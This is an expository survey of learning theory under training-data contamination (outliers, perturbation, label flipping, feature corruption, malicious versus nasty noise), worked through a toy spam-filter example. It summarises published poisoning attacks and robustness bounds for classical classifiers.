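# Contamination scenarios for learning classifiers: outliers, perturbed data, flipped labels and corrupted features

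## What does it mean to contaminate a classifier's training data?

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into categories, such as email into spam and legitimate mail. In machine learning, a learning algorithm, or learner, derives this rule from training data, a collection of past cases labeled with the correct answers. Contaminating the training data means changing it so that it no longer represents the cases the classifier will be used on. This can be accidental, as when annotators make careless mistakes or sensors malfunction. It can also be deliberate, as when a spammer sends messages that end up in the training data of the filter the spammer wants to get past.

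An attacker can do damage by contaminating only a small fraction of the training data. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how strongly it indicates spam. The attack messages contained long lists of ordinary words. After training on these messages as spam, the filter treated ordinary words as evidence of spam and began to filter out legitimate mail. With 10,000 messages in the initial training set, 101 attack messages, about 1 per cent of the total, made the filter unusable.

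A contamination scenario specifies what an adversary may change in the training data and how much of it. The damage an adversary can do depends on what it can change. To compare scenarios, we first need to describe what learning achieves without an adversary.

### Learning from clean examples

Suppose a toy spam filter records two numbers about each message, how many links it contains and how many words it contains from a fixed list of sales terms. These numbers are the message's features, and the right answer, spam or legitimate, is its label. The features and label together make an example. Suppose also that incoming mail consists of ten equally common kinds of message, and the training data contain one of each.

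| Message | Links | Sales words | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | legit |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | legit |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | legit |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | legit |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | legit |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | spam |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | spam |
| 8 | 7 | 5 | spam |
| 9 | 8 | 9 | spam |
| 10 | 9 | 6 | spam |

Untampered examples come from the clean distribution D. Each example has features x and a label y, and a classifier h predicts y from x. The clean error R(h) is the probability that h(x) ≠ y on a fresh example from D. It is also called 0–1 error, because a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, whatever the margin. In the toy case, each row that h gets wrong adds 10 percentage points to R(h).

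The learner is not given the true rule, "spam if there are at least five links". It starts from a concept class, a set of labelling rules assumed to contain the true one. Let this class contain every rule of the form "spam if links ≥ t" or "spam if sales words ≥ t". Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. On the table above, "links ≥ 5" makes no mistakes and the best rules on sales words make two, so ERM returns the true rule.

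For a single rule fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality explains why a good score on past mail should carry over to future mail. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses this standard result as a basic tool. On m independent clean examples, the probability that the rule's training error differs from its clean error by ξ or more is at most 2·exp(−2mξ²). With 1,000 messages and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, this bound is about 1.3 per cent.

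ERM, however, compares many rules at once, and with enough rules, some bad one will look good by luck. This risk depends on how rich the class is, which is usually measured by the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The toy class has VC dimension 2. Suppose one message has more links and another has more sales words. Some rule marks both as spam, some rule marks neither, and a threshold on the right feature marks either one alone. The class can't label three messages in every way, because a threshold on links can single out only the message with the most links, and a threshold on sales words only the one with the most sales words. At least one of the three can therefore never be the only one marked as spam.

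The standard of success is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and must return, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data, a rule whose clean error is below ε. In agnostic learning, which does not assume that the class contains a perfect rule, the target is the error of the best rule in the class plus ε. Up to logarithmic factors, ERM needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension divided by ε when the class contains a perfect rule, and to the VC dimension divided by ε² when it may not. In both cases, ε is the excess error over the best rule in the class, which more data reduces.

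All of this assumes that the distribution D generates the training examples. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) call this the stationarity assumption and point out that an attacker with some control over the data can easily break it. Collecting more data does not solve the problem if the attacker controls a fixed fraction η of the examples, called the contamination rate, because the number of bad examples grows in proportion to the number of good ones.

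### From robust statistics to an adversary

Statisticians had worked on bad data since the 1960s, well before spam became a problem. In the robust statistics that Peter Huber founded, most of the data come from a known kind of model and a small fraction from an unknown source. The statistician assumes the worst about that source to limit the harm it can do. One measure of robustness is the breakdown point, the level of contamination at which an adversary can move an estimate arbitrarily far. The mean of the ten link counts above breaks down when a single count is corrupted, because a large enough value can move it any distance. The median doesn't break down until five of the ten are corrupted.

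A classifier's error is bounded, so the question becomes how large it can get at a given η. Michael Kearns and Ming Li studied this question within Valiant's framework in a 1993 paper on maliciously chosen errors in training data. Security researchers arrived at the same problem through practical work. Barreno and colleagues distinguished causative attacks, which influence training, from exploratory attacks, which look for inputs that an already trained classifier gets wrong. In their history of this research, Biggio and Roli reject the assumption, common in papers on deep networks, that adversarial machine learning began in 2014.

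Barreno and colleagues also saw that to analyse an attack, one must know what fraction of the training data the attacker controls and to what extent. They describe a range from arbitrary control over some examples to a small bias in how the data are generated. They note that the attacker sometimes cannot choose labels at all, because the defender labels the training set carefully by hand.

In their short workshop paper *Understanding the risk factors of learning in adversarial environments*, Nelson, Biggio and Laskov (2011) turned such distinctions into four scenarios: outliers, data perturbation, label flipping and feature-constrained corruption. They objected that traditional learning methods assume benign errors, so they built adversarial corruption into the learning framework and proposed a new robustness criterion, which concerns how far contamination can rotate a classifier's decision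 boundary.

### Four scenarios in one notation

Let S be a clean sample of m examples, where example i has features xᵢ and label yᵢ. The learner receives a sample S′, where example i has features x′ᵢ and label y′ᵢ. A contamination scenario specifies which samples S′ the adversary can produce from S.

- Outliers: Outlier(S) contains every S′ in which (x′ᵢ, y′ᵢ) differs from (xᵢ, yᵢ) in at most ηm rows. Within those rows the adversary may write anything.
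- Data perturbation: Perturb(S) contains every S′ with y′ᵢ = yᵢ and ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ r in every row. The adversary may touch all the examples, but can move none of them further than r.
- Label flipping: Flip(S) contains every S′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ in every row and y′ᵢ ≠ yᵢ in at most ηm rows.
- Feature-constrained corruption: Feature(S) contains every S′ with y′ᵢ = yᵢ in every row and with all features outside a given set J unchanged. The adversary may overwrite the features in J as they please, in as many rows as they please.

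The next table applies one contamination of each kind to the ten messages. Each cell gives the number of links, the number of sales words and the label, with changes in bold. For outliers and flipped labels, the contamination rate is η = 0.2, or two rows. In the perturbation column, each count may change by at most 1. In the last column, J contains only the link count.

| Message | Outliers | Data perturbation | Label flipping | Feature-constrained |
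|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, legit | **1**, 1, legit | 0, 1, legit | **9**, 1, legit |
| 2 | 1, 4, legit | **2**, 4, legit | 1, 4, legit | **9**, 4, legit |
| 3 | 2, 0, legit | **3**, 0, legit | 2, 0, legit | **9**, 0, legit |
| 4 | 3, 2, legit | **4**, 2, legit | 3, 2, legit | **9**, 2, legit |
| 5 | 4, 8, legit | **5**, 8, legit | 4, 8, legit | **9**, 8, legit |
| 6 | **7, 5, legit** | **6**, 3, spam | 5, 3, **legit** | **10**, 3, spam |
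| 7 | **7, 5, legit** | **7**, 7, spam | 6, 7, **legit** | **10**, 7, spam |
| 8 | 7, 5, spam | **8**, 5, spam | 7, 5, spam | **10**, 5, spam |
| 9 | 8, 9, spam | **9**, 9, spam | 8, 9, spam | **10**, 9, spam |
| 10 | 9, 6, spam | **10**, 6, spam | 9, 6, spam | **10**, 6, spam |
| Rule from ERM | links ≥ 8 | links ≥ 6 | links ≥ 7 | links ≥ 10 |
| Clean error | 30% | 10% | 20% | 50% |

In the last column, the adversary has made the link count predict the training labels perfectly but useless for classifying real mail, so the resulting filter lets all spam through. The change would not have affected a learner that used only sales words, and its error would have stayed at 20 per cent.

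Each scenario has a plausible counterpart in practice. The dictionary messages used against SpamBayes were a restricted kind of outlier, since the attacker added them to the honest mail without replacing any of it, and they were always labelled as spam. Label flipping is a danger wherever users supply the labels. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, give the example of collaborative spam filtering, where an attacker with an ordinary account can mislabel their own messages. Barreno and colleagues describe an attack that corrupted features, the "red herring" attack by James Newsome and others on Polygraph, a program that learned to recognise computer viruses that keep changing their form. The attackers planted irrelevant features in all the malicious training examples, so Polygraph learned to require them. They then left those features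 out of the real attack, and Polygraph failed to detect it.

Every sample in Flip(S) is also in Outlier(S) at the same η, because an adversary who can rewrite a whole row can change just its label. Any guarantee against outliers therefore also covers flipped labels, though it may be more pessimistic than necessary. Neither the outlier set nor the perturbation set contains the other, because an outlier adversary can change a few rows arbitrarily, while a perturbation adversary can change every row but only slightly.

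The definition of Outlier(S) lets the adversary choose which rows to contaminate, as in the nasty noise model. In the malicious noise model, the rows are selected at random and the adversary controls only their contents.

### The worst case

Let A(S) stand for any of the four sets, and L(S′) for the rule that a learner L returns on the sample S′. The worst-case contamination bound is the largest clean error over all the samples the scenario allows:

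max R(L(S′)) over all S′ in A(S).

The error in this expression is measured on the clean distribution D, even though the learner trained on S′. The maximum comes after the choice of L, so the adversary knows which algorithm they face. Barreno and colleagues also have the defender move first in their game between attacker and defender, following the habit in computer security of overestimating an attacker rather than underestimating one. Since S is a random draw, theorems about the bound usually hold with probability at least 1 − δ over that draw.

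Trying some attacks and recording the worst result can underestimate the worst case, as the toy filter shows. With two flips, the obvious choice is to change the labels of messages 6 and 7, the spam nearest the boundary, which gives a clean error of 20 per cent. Flipping messages 7 and 8 instead does more damage. The true rule then makes two mistakes on the training data while "links ≥ 8" makes only one, on message 6, so ERM picks "links ≥ 8" and its clean error is 30 per cent. If messages 8 and 9 are flipped, "links ≥ 9" ties with the true rule at two mistakes each. If ERM picks "links ≥ 9", the clean error reaches its worst case of 40 per cent, twice what a tester who stopped after the first attack would have reported.

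No pair of flips can push the error above 40 per cent. Testing attacks would prove this only if we tried them all, but a short argument covers every pair. After two flips, the true rule makes at most two mistakes on the training data, so the rule that ERM returns also makes at most two. The returned rule may also disagree with the truth on up to two flipped rows without those disagreements counting as training mistakes. It is therefore wrong on at most four of the ten rows.

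For ten messages, one could also check every case, since there are only 56 ways to flip at most two labels. With 10,000 messages and exactly 100 flips, there are more than 10²⁴⁰ ways. Xiao and colleagues wrote the label-flipping problem for support vector machines, a standard kind of classifier, as such a maximum over all labellings that differ from the original in at most a fixed number of places. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method for solving it exactly is known. They therefore used heuristics, one of which lets the labels take values between the two classes, follows the gradient uphill and rounds the result. The damage found this way is a lower limit on the worst case, because an actual set of flips causes it. A search that finds little damage may have missed flips that do more.

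In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang observed that researchers had proposed many attacks and defences but understood little about a defence's worst-case loss against a determined attacker. They computed approximate upper bounds on this loss across a broad family of attacks, for defenders who remove outliers and then train on the remaining data.

The worst-case bound above applies to one given learner. To find the best that any learner could achieve in the same scenario, we choose L to minimize the worst case over both the true rules in the concept class and the samples in A(S). If we didn't include the true rules in that maximum, the problem would be trivial, because a learner that ignored its data and always returned the right rule would be optimal.

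The two questions can have different answers, even on a table of ten rows. Suppose the learner receives the table with only messages 6, 7 and 10 marked as spam, and knows that the adversary could flip two labels. The true rule could be "links ≥ 5", with messages 8 and 9 flipped to non-spam, or "links ≥ 9", with messages 6 and 7 flipped to spam. Both cases produce the same data, so no learner can tell them apart. The two rules disagree on messages 6 to 9, so any answer a classifier gives on one of these messages is wrong in one of the two cases. This adds up to at least four mistakes across both cases, and therefore at least two in one of them, so no learner can guarantee an error rate below 20 per cent here. ERM can be wrong on 40 per cent. The rule "links ≥ 7" would be wrong on exactly two rows in either case, but ERM never returns it because it makes four mistakes on the table the learner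 receives.

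## Does it matter whether the adversary chooses which examples become outliers?

In the toy filter's outlier scenario, the adversary picked messages 6 and 7 and rewrote them. A spammer who can only send mail has less freedom, because the honest messages that a bad rule would misclassify stay in the training data. Learning theorists model these situations separately, and a guarantee proved in one model does not automatically hold in another. The models differ in who picks the examples, what the adversary has seen by then, and whether the adversary can choose clean examples to delete.

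### Four outlier models

In Huber contamination, the simplest scenario, the adversary picks an outlier distribution O before any data are drawn. The learner then receives independent draws from the mixture (1 − η)D + ηO. Each example is an outlier with probability η, and the adversary neither sees the sample nor chooses which examples are outliers.

Malicious noise, which Valiant introduced in 1985 and Kearns and Li analysed in 1993, corrupts the sample one example at a time. For each clean example, a coin lands heads with probability η. If it does, the adversary replaces the example with anything they like, knowing the earlier examples but not the later ones; otherwise, the learner gets the clean example. In a variant called strong malicious noise, the adversary sees the whole sample and all the coin tosses before choosing the replacements.

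*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) also lets the adversary choose which examples to replace. The nasty adversary sees all m clean examples and replaces some of them with arbitrary ones. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) notes that in the now-standard version, the number of replacements follows the same binomial distribution as under malicious noise. The adversary therefore doesn't get a larger budget. A fixed-rate version, which matches the set Outlier(S), allows exactly ⌊ηm⌋ replacements.

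Under total-variation contamination, the adversary replaces D with any distribution D′ within total-variation distance η of it, and the learner receives independent draws from D′. This distance is the largest difference between an event's probability under D and its probability under D′. The adversary can remove any part of the clean distribution with total probability up to η and add the same amount of something else. They can delete whole kinds of example this way, but must decide which before seeing the sample.

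| Model | Who picks the examples? | What has the adversary seen? | Can they delete clean examples of their choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | Chance | None of the sample | No |
| Malicious | Chance | Earlier examples | No |
| Strong malicious | Chance | Whole sample and all coin tosses | No |
| Total variation | Adversary, by kind of example | None of the sample | Yes, by kind |
| Nasty | Adversary, row by row | Whole sample | Yes |

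In all five rows, the adversary knows D, the true rule and the learning algorithm. Malicious noise destroys clean examples at random, so the survivors are still a fair sample of D. *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (2026) identifies the nasty adversary's new power as the ability to remove clean examples it finds inconvenient.

The terminology varies. Statisticians call nasty noise "strong contamination." Diochnos uses "noise" only when chance decides which examples the adversary may corrupt, and "poisoning attack" when the adversary chooses the examples and has a budget set in advance. By that definition, fixed-rate nasty noise is a poisoning attack, although the introduction to Diochnos's chapter lists nasty noise among the noise frameworks.

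### The same twenty messages under both models

Suppose a sample has 20 messages, one for each link count from 0 to 19. The true rule is "spam if links ≥ 10", and clean mail consists of these 20 kinds in equal shares. The learner runs ERM over thresholds on the link count. At η = 0.2 the adversary can expect to replace four messages. The malicious adversary here is the strong kind, who also sees everything first, so the comparison isolates the effect of choosing which messages to replace. Suppose the coins mark the messages with 2, 7, 13 and 18 links.

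| | Strong malicious noise | Nasty noise |
|---|---|---|
| Link counts of the replaced messages | 2, 7, 13, 18 | 10, 11, 12, 13 |
| Messages put in their place | Four with 13 links, marked legit | Four with 16 links, marked legit |
| Training mistakes of the true rule | 4 | 4 |
| Rule from ERM | links ≥ 14 | links ≥ 17 |
| Training mistakes of that rule | 3 (links 10, 11, 12) | 3 (links 14, 15, 16) |
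| Clean error | 20% | 35% |

Under malicious noise, chance removed only one of the spam messages near the boundary. The messages with 10, 11 and 12 links survived, and each counts as an error for a rule that lets it through. The four planted messages can outweigh those three but no more. The nasty adversary removes the four spam messages nearest the boundary, then uses the planted ones to outweigh the next three. If ERM breaks ties in the adversary's favour, the error can reach 25 per cent under malicious noise and 40 per cent under nasty noise. These figures here equal η/(1 − η) and 2η, the best guarantees possible for deterministic classifiers under the two models.

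With unlimited computing time, the difference never gets much worse than this. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) recall that, given enough data and a class of finite VC dimension, ERM by brute-force search achieves an error proportional to η under either model. Such a search is usually far too slow, so they studied learners that must run in polynomial time.

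### What the adversary gains by seeing the sample

Unlike an ordinary malicious adversary, a nasty one can delete examples and knows the whole sample when acting. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, studied the value of that knowledge by comparing adaptive adversaries, who corrupt the sample after seeing it, with oblivious adversaries, who must commit to a corrupted distribution before the sample is drawn. Nasty noise at a fixed rate is the adaptive counterpart of total-variation contamination.

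They proved that knowledge of the sample gives the adversary little, for a very general range of corruptions. Suppose a learner that uses m examples withstands the oblivious adversary. To withstand the adaptive one, collect a larger sample of M examples, pick m of them at random and run the same learner on those. It is enough that

M = O(m⁴ (ln d)² / τ⁴),

where d is the number of different examples into which the adversary may turn a given one (counting the original), and τ is the largest acceptable difference between the two success probabilities. For an adversary who can only flip binary labels, d is 2.

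Blanc and Valiant give a simple case where no oblivious adversary can match an adaptive one without randomising, which rules out the obvious proof of pairing each adaptive adversary with a single oblivious one. Let the data be fair coin tosses, recorded as 0s and 1s, and let the adversary change up to half of them. The adaptive adversary overwrites whichever value is rarer, so the learner sees all 0s or all 1s, each half the time. Independent draws from a single distribution can't produce that pattern. An oblivious adversary can produce it by first tossing a coin to choose between "always 0" and "always 1". This randomisation adds no power, because at least one of the two options does as much damage as their average.

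The general proof splits every adaptive strategy into cases like these. Within each case, the subsample must look like independent draws from a distribution that the oblivious adversary is allowed to choose. Blanc and Valiant define the cases by the values in a modest number of randomly chosen rows. The pinning lemma shows that, given those values, small groups of the remaining rows are close to independent. Making every possible dataset its own case would also make the draws look independent, but the oblivious adversary might not be allowed to choose their distribution, because they would all come from the M values in that dataset while D could spread over billions.

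For a learner that needs 1,000 examples, m⁴ alone is a trillion, so the theorem is more useful for showing what is possible in polynomial time than as a practical method. Some increase in the number of examples is unavoidable. Suppose the task is to estimate the size of an unknown subset of N values, given examples drawn uniformly from that subset. About √N examples are enough when an oblivious adversary deletes a fraction of the data, but about N are needed when the adversary is adaptive, ignoring logarithmic factors.

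In other statistical tasks, the answer depends on the problem. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023), by Clément Canonne and colleagues, proves that testing the mean of a Gaussian distribution takes strictly more examples against an adaptive adversary than against an oblivious one, even if the adversary may only add data, but gives strong evidence that the gap disappears for efficient algorithms. For deciding between two known distributions, *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) finds that the two adversaries require comparable sample sizes after a slight adjustment of the contamination rate. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) shows that, over infinite domains, some classes of distributions are learnable when an oblivious adversary adds data but not when an adaptive one does.

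For classifiers on finite domains, Blanc and Valiant show that Huber contamination, its fully adaptive version, and malicious noise, which lies between them, are all equivalent up to a polynomial increase in sample size. Any larger difference between malicious and nasty noise must therefore come from the nasty adversary's ability to delete clean examples.

### A learner that must handle every distribution

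In Valiant's original framework, a learner has to succeed whatever distribution D the examples come from. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) justifies this requirement on the grounds that we may know little about the settings in which a learner will have to work. The requirement makes learning harder, but it also removes most of what an adversary could gain by deleting examples.

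Blanc and colleagues proved that any concept class that can be learned efficiently under malicious noise at rate η, for every distribution, can also be learned efficiently under nasty noise at the same rate. If the algorithm for malicious noise guarantees a clean error of at most e, the one for nasty noise guarantees at most 1.01(e(1 − η) + η), and any constant above 1 could replace the 1.01.

The proof uses the two oblivious models as intermediate steps. A malicious adversary can imitate a Huber adversary by drawing from O whenever the coin lands heads, so a learner that withstands malicious noise also withstands Huber contamination.

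The argument must next handle deletion, which total-variation contamination allows and Huber contamination does not. Suppose the adversary removes every message with 10 to 13 links from the toy mail and plants other messages instead. The remaining clean messages are a fair sample of a different mail stream, in which messages with 10 to 13 links never occur. The training data look exactly as if D were that stream and a Huber adversary had added outliers to it. Since the learner works for every distribution, its error on the reduced stream is at most e. It may be wrong on every message with 10 to 13 links. Those messages make up η of the real mail and the reduced stream makes up the other 1 − η, so the error on the real mail is at most e(1 − η) + η.

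Random subsampling then extends the guarantee to fixed-rate nasty noise. In standard nasty noise, the number of replacements can exceed ηM, but the expected excess is at most about √M rows. A random subsample of m rows includes any of these excess rows with probability at most about m/√M, which is negligible once M is much larger than m².

This equivalence yields nasty-noise versions of two methods previously known only for malicious noise. Servedio showed in 2003 how to boost a classifier that is slightly better than guessing into an accurate one under malicious noise. Kearns and Li had shown that any efficient learner that needs m clean examples can be adapted to tolerate malicious noise at a rate of about (log m)/m. At that rate, a batch of m examples is entirely clean with probability roughly one over a power of m, so a learner that tries enough batches can expect to find a clean one.

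### A learner built for one distribution

Many learning algorithms have guarantees only for a particular distribution, often the uniform one. The argument about the reduced mail stream does not hold for these algorithms, because they may fail on the stream the adversary leaves behind.

Blanc and colleagues showed that letting the adversary choose which examples to corrupt can do arbitrarily large damage. Their result assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert and on which much of cryptography depends. For any constant r, they constructed a concept class that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately on uniformly distributed inputs under malicious noise at some rate η. No efficient algorithm can reach 51 per cent accuracy on the same class under nasty noise at rate η/r.

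The construction hides a secret in the labels. It divides the inputs into a "key side" and a "value side". The key side consists of blocks, and all inputs in a block have the same label, which is one bit of a codeword. On the value side, a pseudorandom function generates the labels, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish them from coin tosses without the function's key. That key depends on the codeword and on a second, very short string, so a learner has to recover the codeword from the key side to do better than guessing on the value side.

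A malicious adversary can't remove the true labels from a block. At best, it can add about as many examples with the opposite label. The learner uses the known distribution to calculate how many clean examples each block should contain. If both labels reach that number, it marks the bit as unknown. The adversary can therefore erase bits but can't make the learner decode one incorrectly. Even after many erasures, an efficient algorithm can use the code to narrow the codeword down to a short list. The learner then tries each candidate with every possible short string and keeps the combination that fits the data best.

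A nasty adversary can change the bits themselves. Every codeword in the class consists almost entirely of +1s, so the adversary can relabel every example in the few −1 blocks as +1 and stay within its noise limit. The key side then looks the same for every codeword, and the learner can learn only from the pseudorandom labels.

This separation shows that no general conversion exists for a fixed distribution, but we can infer little from it about ordinary data. In one instance of the proof, a nasty rate of 2⁻¹⁶, or about 0.0015 per cent, reduces every efficient learner to guessing on the value side, while the special learner tolerates malicious noise at about 0.013 per cent. Larger ratios between the two require still lower rates. The class is also artificial, and Blanc and colleagues leave open which natural conditions on a class would rule out such a gap. The separation does not contradict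 the equivalence for learners that must handle every distribution, because no efficient algorithm could learn this class even from clean data if all inputs came from the value side.

### Learners that ignore contradictions

The special learner succeeds because it uses contradictions. If the same message appears once as spam and once as legitimate, at least one of the two examples must be corrupt, so the learner can infer where the adversary has changed the data. It is more common to discard both examples, and Blanc and colleagues call an algorithm that does this an ICE learner, for "ignore contradictory examples". Any algorithm that relies only on averages of terms of the form g(x)·y, with labels +1 and −1, can work this way, because the two examples in a contradictory pair cancel out.

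For ICE learners the gap shrinks to a factor of two, even for a fixed distribution. If an efficient ICE learner tolerates malicious noise at rate η, then an efficient learner with almost the same error exists for nasty noise at any fixed fraction of η below one half. A malicious adversary can effectively delete a clean example by adding one that contradicts it, because an ICE learner ignores both. It can therefore imitate any nasty adversary by using two corrupted examples for each replacement, one to cancel the clean example and one to add the new one.

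The factor of two is the best possible, again if one-way functions exist. An example is another class with a key side and a value side, where the key side contains 1.1 per cent of the inputs. A nasty adversary at a rate of 0.6 per cent can replace half of the key-side examples with contradictions of the other half, which leaves no information about the key. With a malicious adversary at a rate of 1 per cent, clean key-side examples still make up about 1.09 per cent of the sample, so the adversary can't cancel them all. An ICE learner can then recover the key by guessing each bit at random, with odds that depend on the margin between the two labels. A majority vote in each block would not work, because the adversary could win a block's vote by a single example.

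### Why held-out data can mislead

With subsampling alone, reducing the failure probability δ requires a sample that grows as a power of 1/δ. On clean data, the learner can use far fewer examples by splitting the data into batches, training one classifier on each, and keeping the one that makes the fewest mistakes on a held-out set. The chance that every batch fails falls exponentially with the number of batches.

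Blanc and colleagues proved that this can fail completely under nasty noise. In their counterexample, the true rule gives every message the same label. Their contrived learner finds that label by majority vote and returns the true rule, say, 95 per cent of the time. Otherwise it searches its batch for a special message that lists other messages, and returns a rule that is right on the listed messages and wrong on all other ordinary mail.

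The nasty adversary replaces a fraction of the sample with copies of one such message, which has a correct label and lists every message in the original sample, including those that will end up in the held-out set. Nearly every batch contains a copy, so the bad rules make no mistakes on the held-out set. But they are wrong on at least 99 per cent of clean mail, because there are 100 times as many possible messages as rows in the sample. The learner can't use the held-out set to distinguish these rules from the true one, and its chance of choosing a bad rule stays at about 5 per cent, however many batches it trains on.

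The trick works because the adversary sees the held-out messages before writing the training messages. A defender who collects a clean test set after training can still rely on Hoeffding's inequality. For defenders who have only one contaminated sample, Blanc and colleagues devised a method that randomly splits the data into k groups and trains a classifier on each. It then answers every new input with a classifier drawn at random from the k, instead of selecting the best one. The error of this randomised hypothesis is the average error of the k classifiers.

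Shuffling makes the clean versions of the groups independent of one another, and the numbers of corrupted rows in each group are independent too. The adversary can still coordinate the corruptions across groups, but this helps them little. Suppose they could push the average error well above its expected level with probability δ. When k is large compared with ln(1/δ), a typical group from those cases would still look almost like an ordinary one. The adversary could then use the same corruption against a single run and push the original learner's error above its guaranteed level, contradicting its guarantee.

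The number of groups grows only with ln(1/δ), but with the inverse square of the added error. With the constants in the proof, an added error of at most 5 percentage points and a failure probability of one in a million require about 26,000 groups. For learners that must handle every distribution, Blanc and colleagues also give a conversion that returns a deterministic classifier, but its sample size grows as a power of 1/δ. They leave open whether a deterministic classifier can match the randomised one.

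## How small an error can any learner guarantee when examples are replaced?

No learner that returns a deterministic classifier can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η) under malicious noise or 2η under nasty noise, however much data and computing time it has. A learner can guarantee a smaller error if its classifier may randomize its predictions.

### Two rules that produce the same data

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li asked what the highest rate of malicious noise is that any learning algorithm could tolerate, regardless of its running time. To answer this, they used the method of induced distributions, in which the adversary makes the training data look the same under two different true rules, as in the earlier ten-message table.

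Kearns and Li let the learner draw positive and negative examples from separate sources. Diochnos gives a version with a single clean distribution. Suppose mail consists of only two kinds of message, u and v. Two rules in the concept class agree that u is spam but disagree about v, as "links ≥ 5" and "links ≥ 6" do if u has nine links and v has five. Let v make up a share e of clean mail. Whenever the coin gives the adversary an example to write, they submit v with the wrong label. The learner then receives:

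- u, labelled spam, with probability (1 − η)(1 − e);
- v with its true label, with probability (1 − η)e;
- v with the wrong label, with probability η.

If (1 − η)e = η, then v appears with each label equally often, and the data have the same distribution whichever rule is true. A deterministic classifier must label v either spam or legitimate, so under one of the two rules it is wrong on every copy of v and its clean error is e. A learner that gets below e with probability 1 − δ under one rule must therefore fail with probability 1 − δ under the other.

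Solving the equation for the noise rate gives η = e/(1 + e). At this rate, no learner can guarantee an error below e with a deterministic classifier. A higher rate doesn't make the task easier, because the adversary can use the surplus to supply honest examples. To guarantee an error below 1 per cent, a learner needs a malicious noise rate below about 0.99 per cent. Solving for e instead gives η/(1 − η), the smallest error a learner can hope to guarantee at a given rate. When η is 10 per cent, this is 11.1 per cent. The adversary in this argument plants the same example every time and never looks at the sample, so a Huber adversary could do as much damage.

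Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz used the same idea for nasty noise. A nasty adversary can choose which rows to corrupt, so it can target those that contain v. Suppose v makes up 2η of clean mail and the adversary flips the label on half of its copies, which is exactly the contamination rate η. Again v appears equally often with each label, so a deterministic classifier may be wrong on every copy of v, and its error can be 2η.

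At η = 10 per cent, the two adversaries produce identical training data from different clean mail:

| | Malicious noise | Nasty noise |
|---|---|---|
| Share of v in clean mail | 11.1% | 20% |
| Training data: u, labelled spam | 80% | 80% |
| Training data: v, labelled spam | 10% | 10% |
| Training data: v, labelled legit | 10% | 10% |
| Worst-case error of a deterministic classifier | 11.1% | 20% |
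| Error if the classifier tosses a fair coin on v | 5.6% | 10% |

### Counting ERM's mistakes

ERM reaches these limits, by the same argument that showed it makes at most four mistakes on ten messages. If the adversary replaces ηm of the m rows, the true rule makes at most ηm mistakes on the training data, and so does ERM's rule. In the worst case, all of the mistakes ERM's rule makes there are on untouched rows.

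Under nasty noise, the returned rule may also be wrong on the clean examples that the adversary removed, which the learner never sees. There are at most ηm of them, so the rule makes at most 2ηm mistakes on the original clean sample. Under malicious noise, the remaining (1 − η)m clean examples are still a fair sample of D, so we can ignore the removed ones. The rule makes at most ηm mistakes on the remaining examples, so its error rate on them is at most η/(1 − η).

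These counts apply to the sample. Extending them to new mail adds at most ε to the error, provided the number of examples is again proportional to the VC dimension divided by ε². This ε can also cover the chance variation in the number of replaced rows.

### What a coin toss gains

In the two-message example, the adversary makes the data look as if a coin toss had decided the label of v, but a deterministic classifier must give every copy of v the same label. Its error is 0 if that label is right and e if it is wrong. Suppose instead that the classifier marks each copy of v as spam with probability q. Its error is then e(1 − q) if v is spam and eq if v is legitimate. The larger of these is smallest at q = ½, when both equal e/2.

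Kearns and Li remarked that all their results also hold for randomised classifiers, but their threshold does not, because a fair coin reaches error e/2 at the noise rate that should rule out any error below e. For randomised classifiers, the two-message example proves only that no learner can guarantee an error below ½·η/(1 − η).

Reaching that limit is harder in general, because real training data rarely show the same message many times with both labels, so the learner has to work out where to hedge. In 1999, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues came close to the limit by memorisation, but they needed more examples than there are possible inputs. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension, they achieved an error of 6/7 of η/(1 − η), but this required solving a combinatorial problem for which they had no efficient method. They asked whether a learner could reach half of η/(1 − η) with a reasonable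 sample. Guy Blanc proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that it can.

### A learner for malicious noise

Blanc's learner looks for a randomised hypothesis h such that, for every rule c in the class, the expected number of mistakes h makes on the rows c gets right is at most half the number of rows c gets wrong.

One of these rules is the true one. It gets every untouched row right and at most ηm rows wrong, so h makes at most ηm/2 mistakes on average on the (1 − η)m untouched rows, an error rate of at most ½·η/(1 − η). The learner doesn't need to know which rule is true or which rows are corrupt, because h meets the requirement for all the rules. ERM's choice meets the same requirement without the factor of one half, so its error rate on the untouched rows is at most η/(1 − η).

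To find such an h, Blanc writes the requirement as a loss function. Let labels be +1 and −1, and let h̄(x) be the average answer of h on input x. The loss of h against c is the average, over all rows (x, y), of

c(x)y·(2 − h̄(x)y) − h̄(x)y.

This expression equals −2 when c gets the row wrong, whatever h answers, and when c gets the row right it equals four times the probability that h is wrong. The loss must therefore be at most 0 for every c. For a fixed c, the loss is linear in h̄, so the loss of a mixture of two classifiers is the same mixture of their losses.

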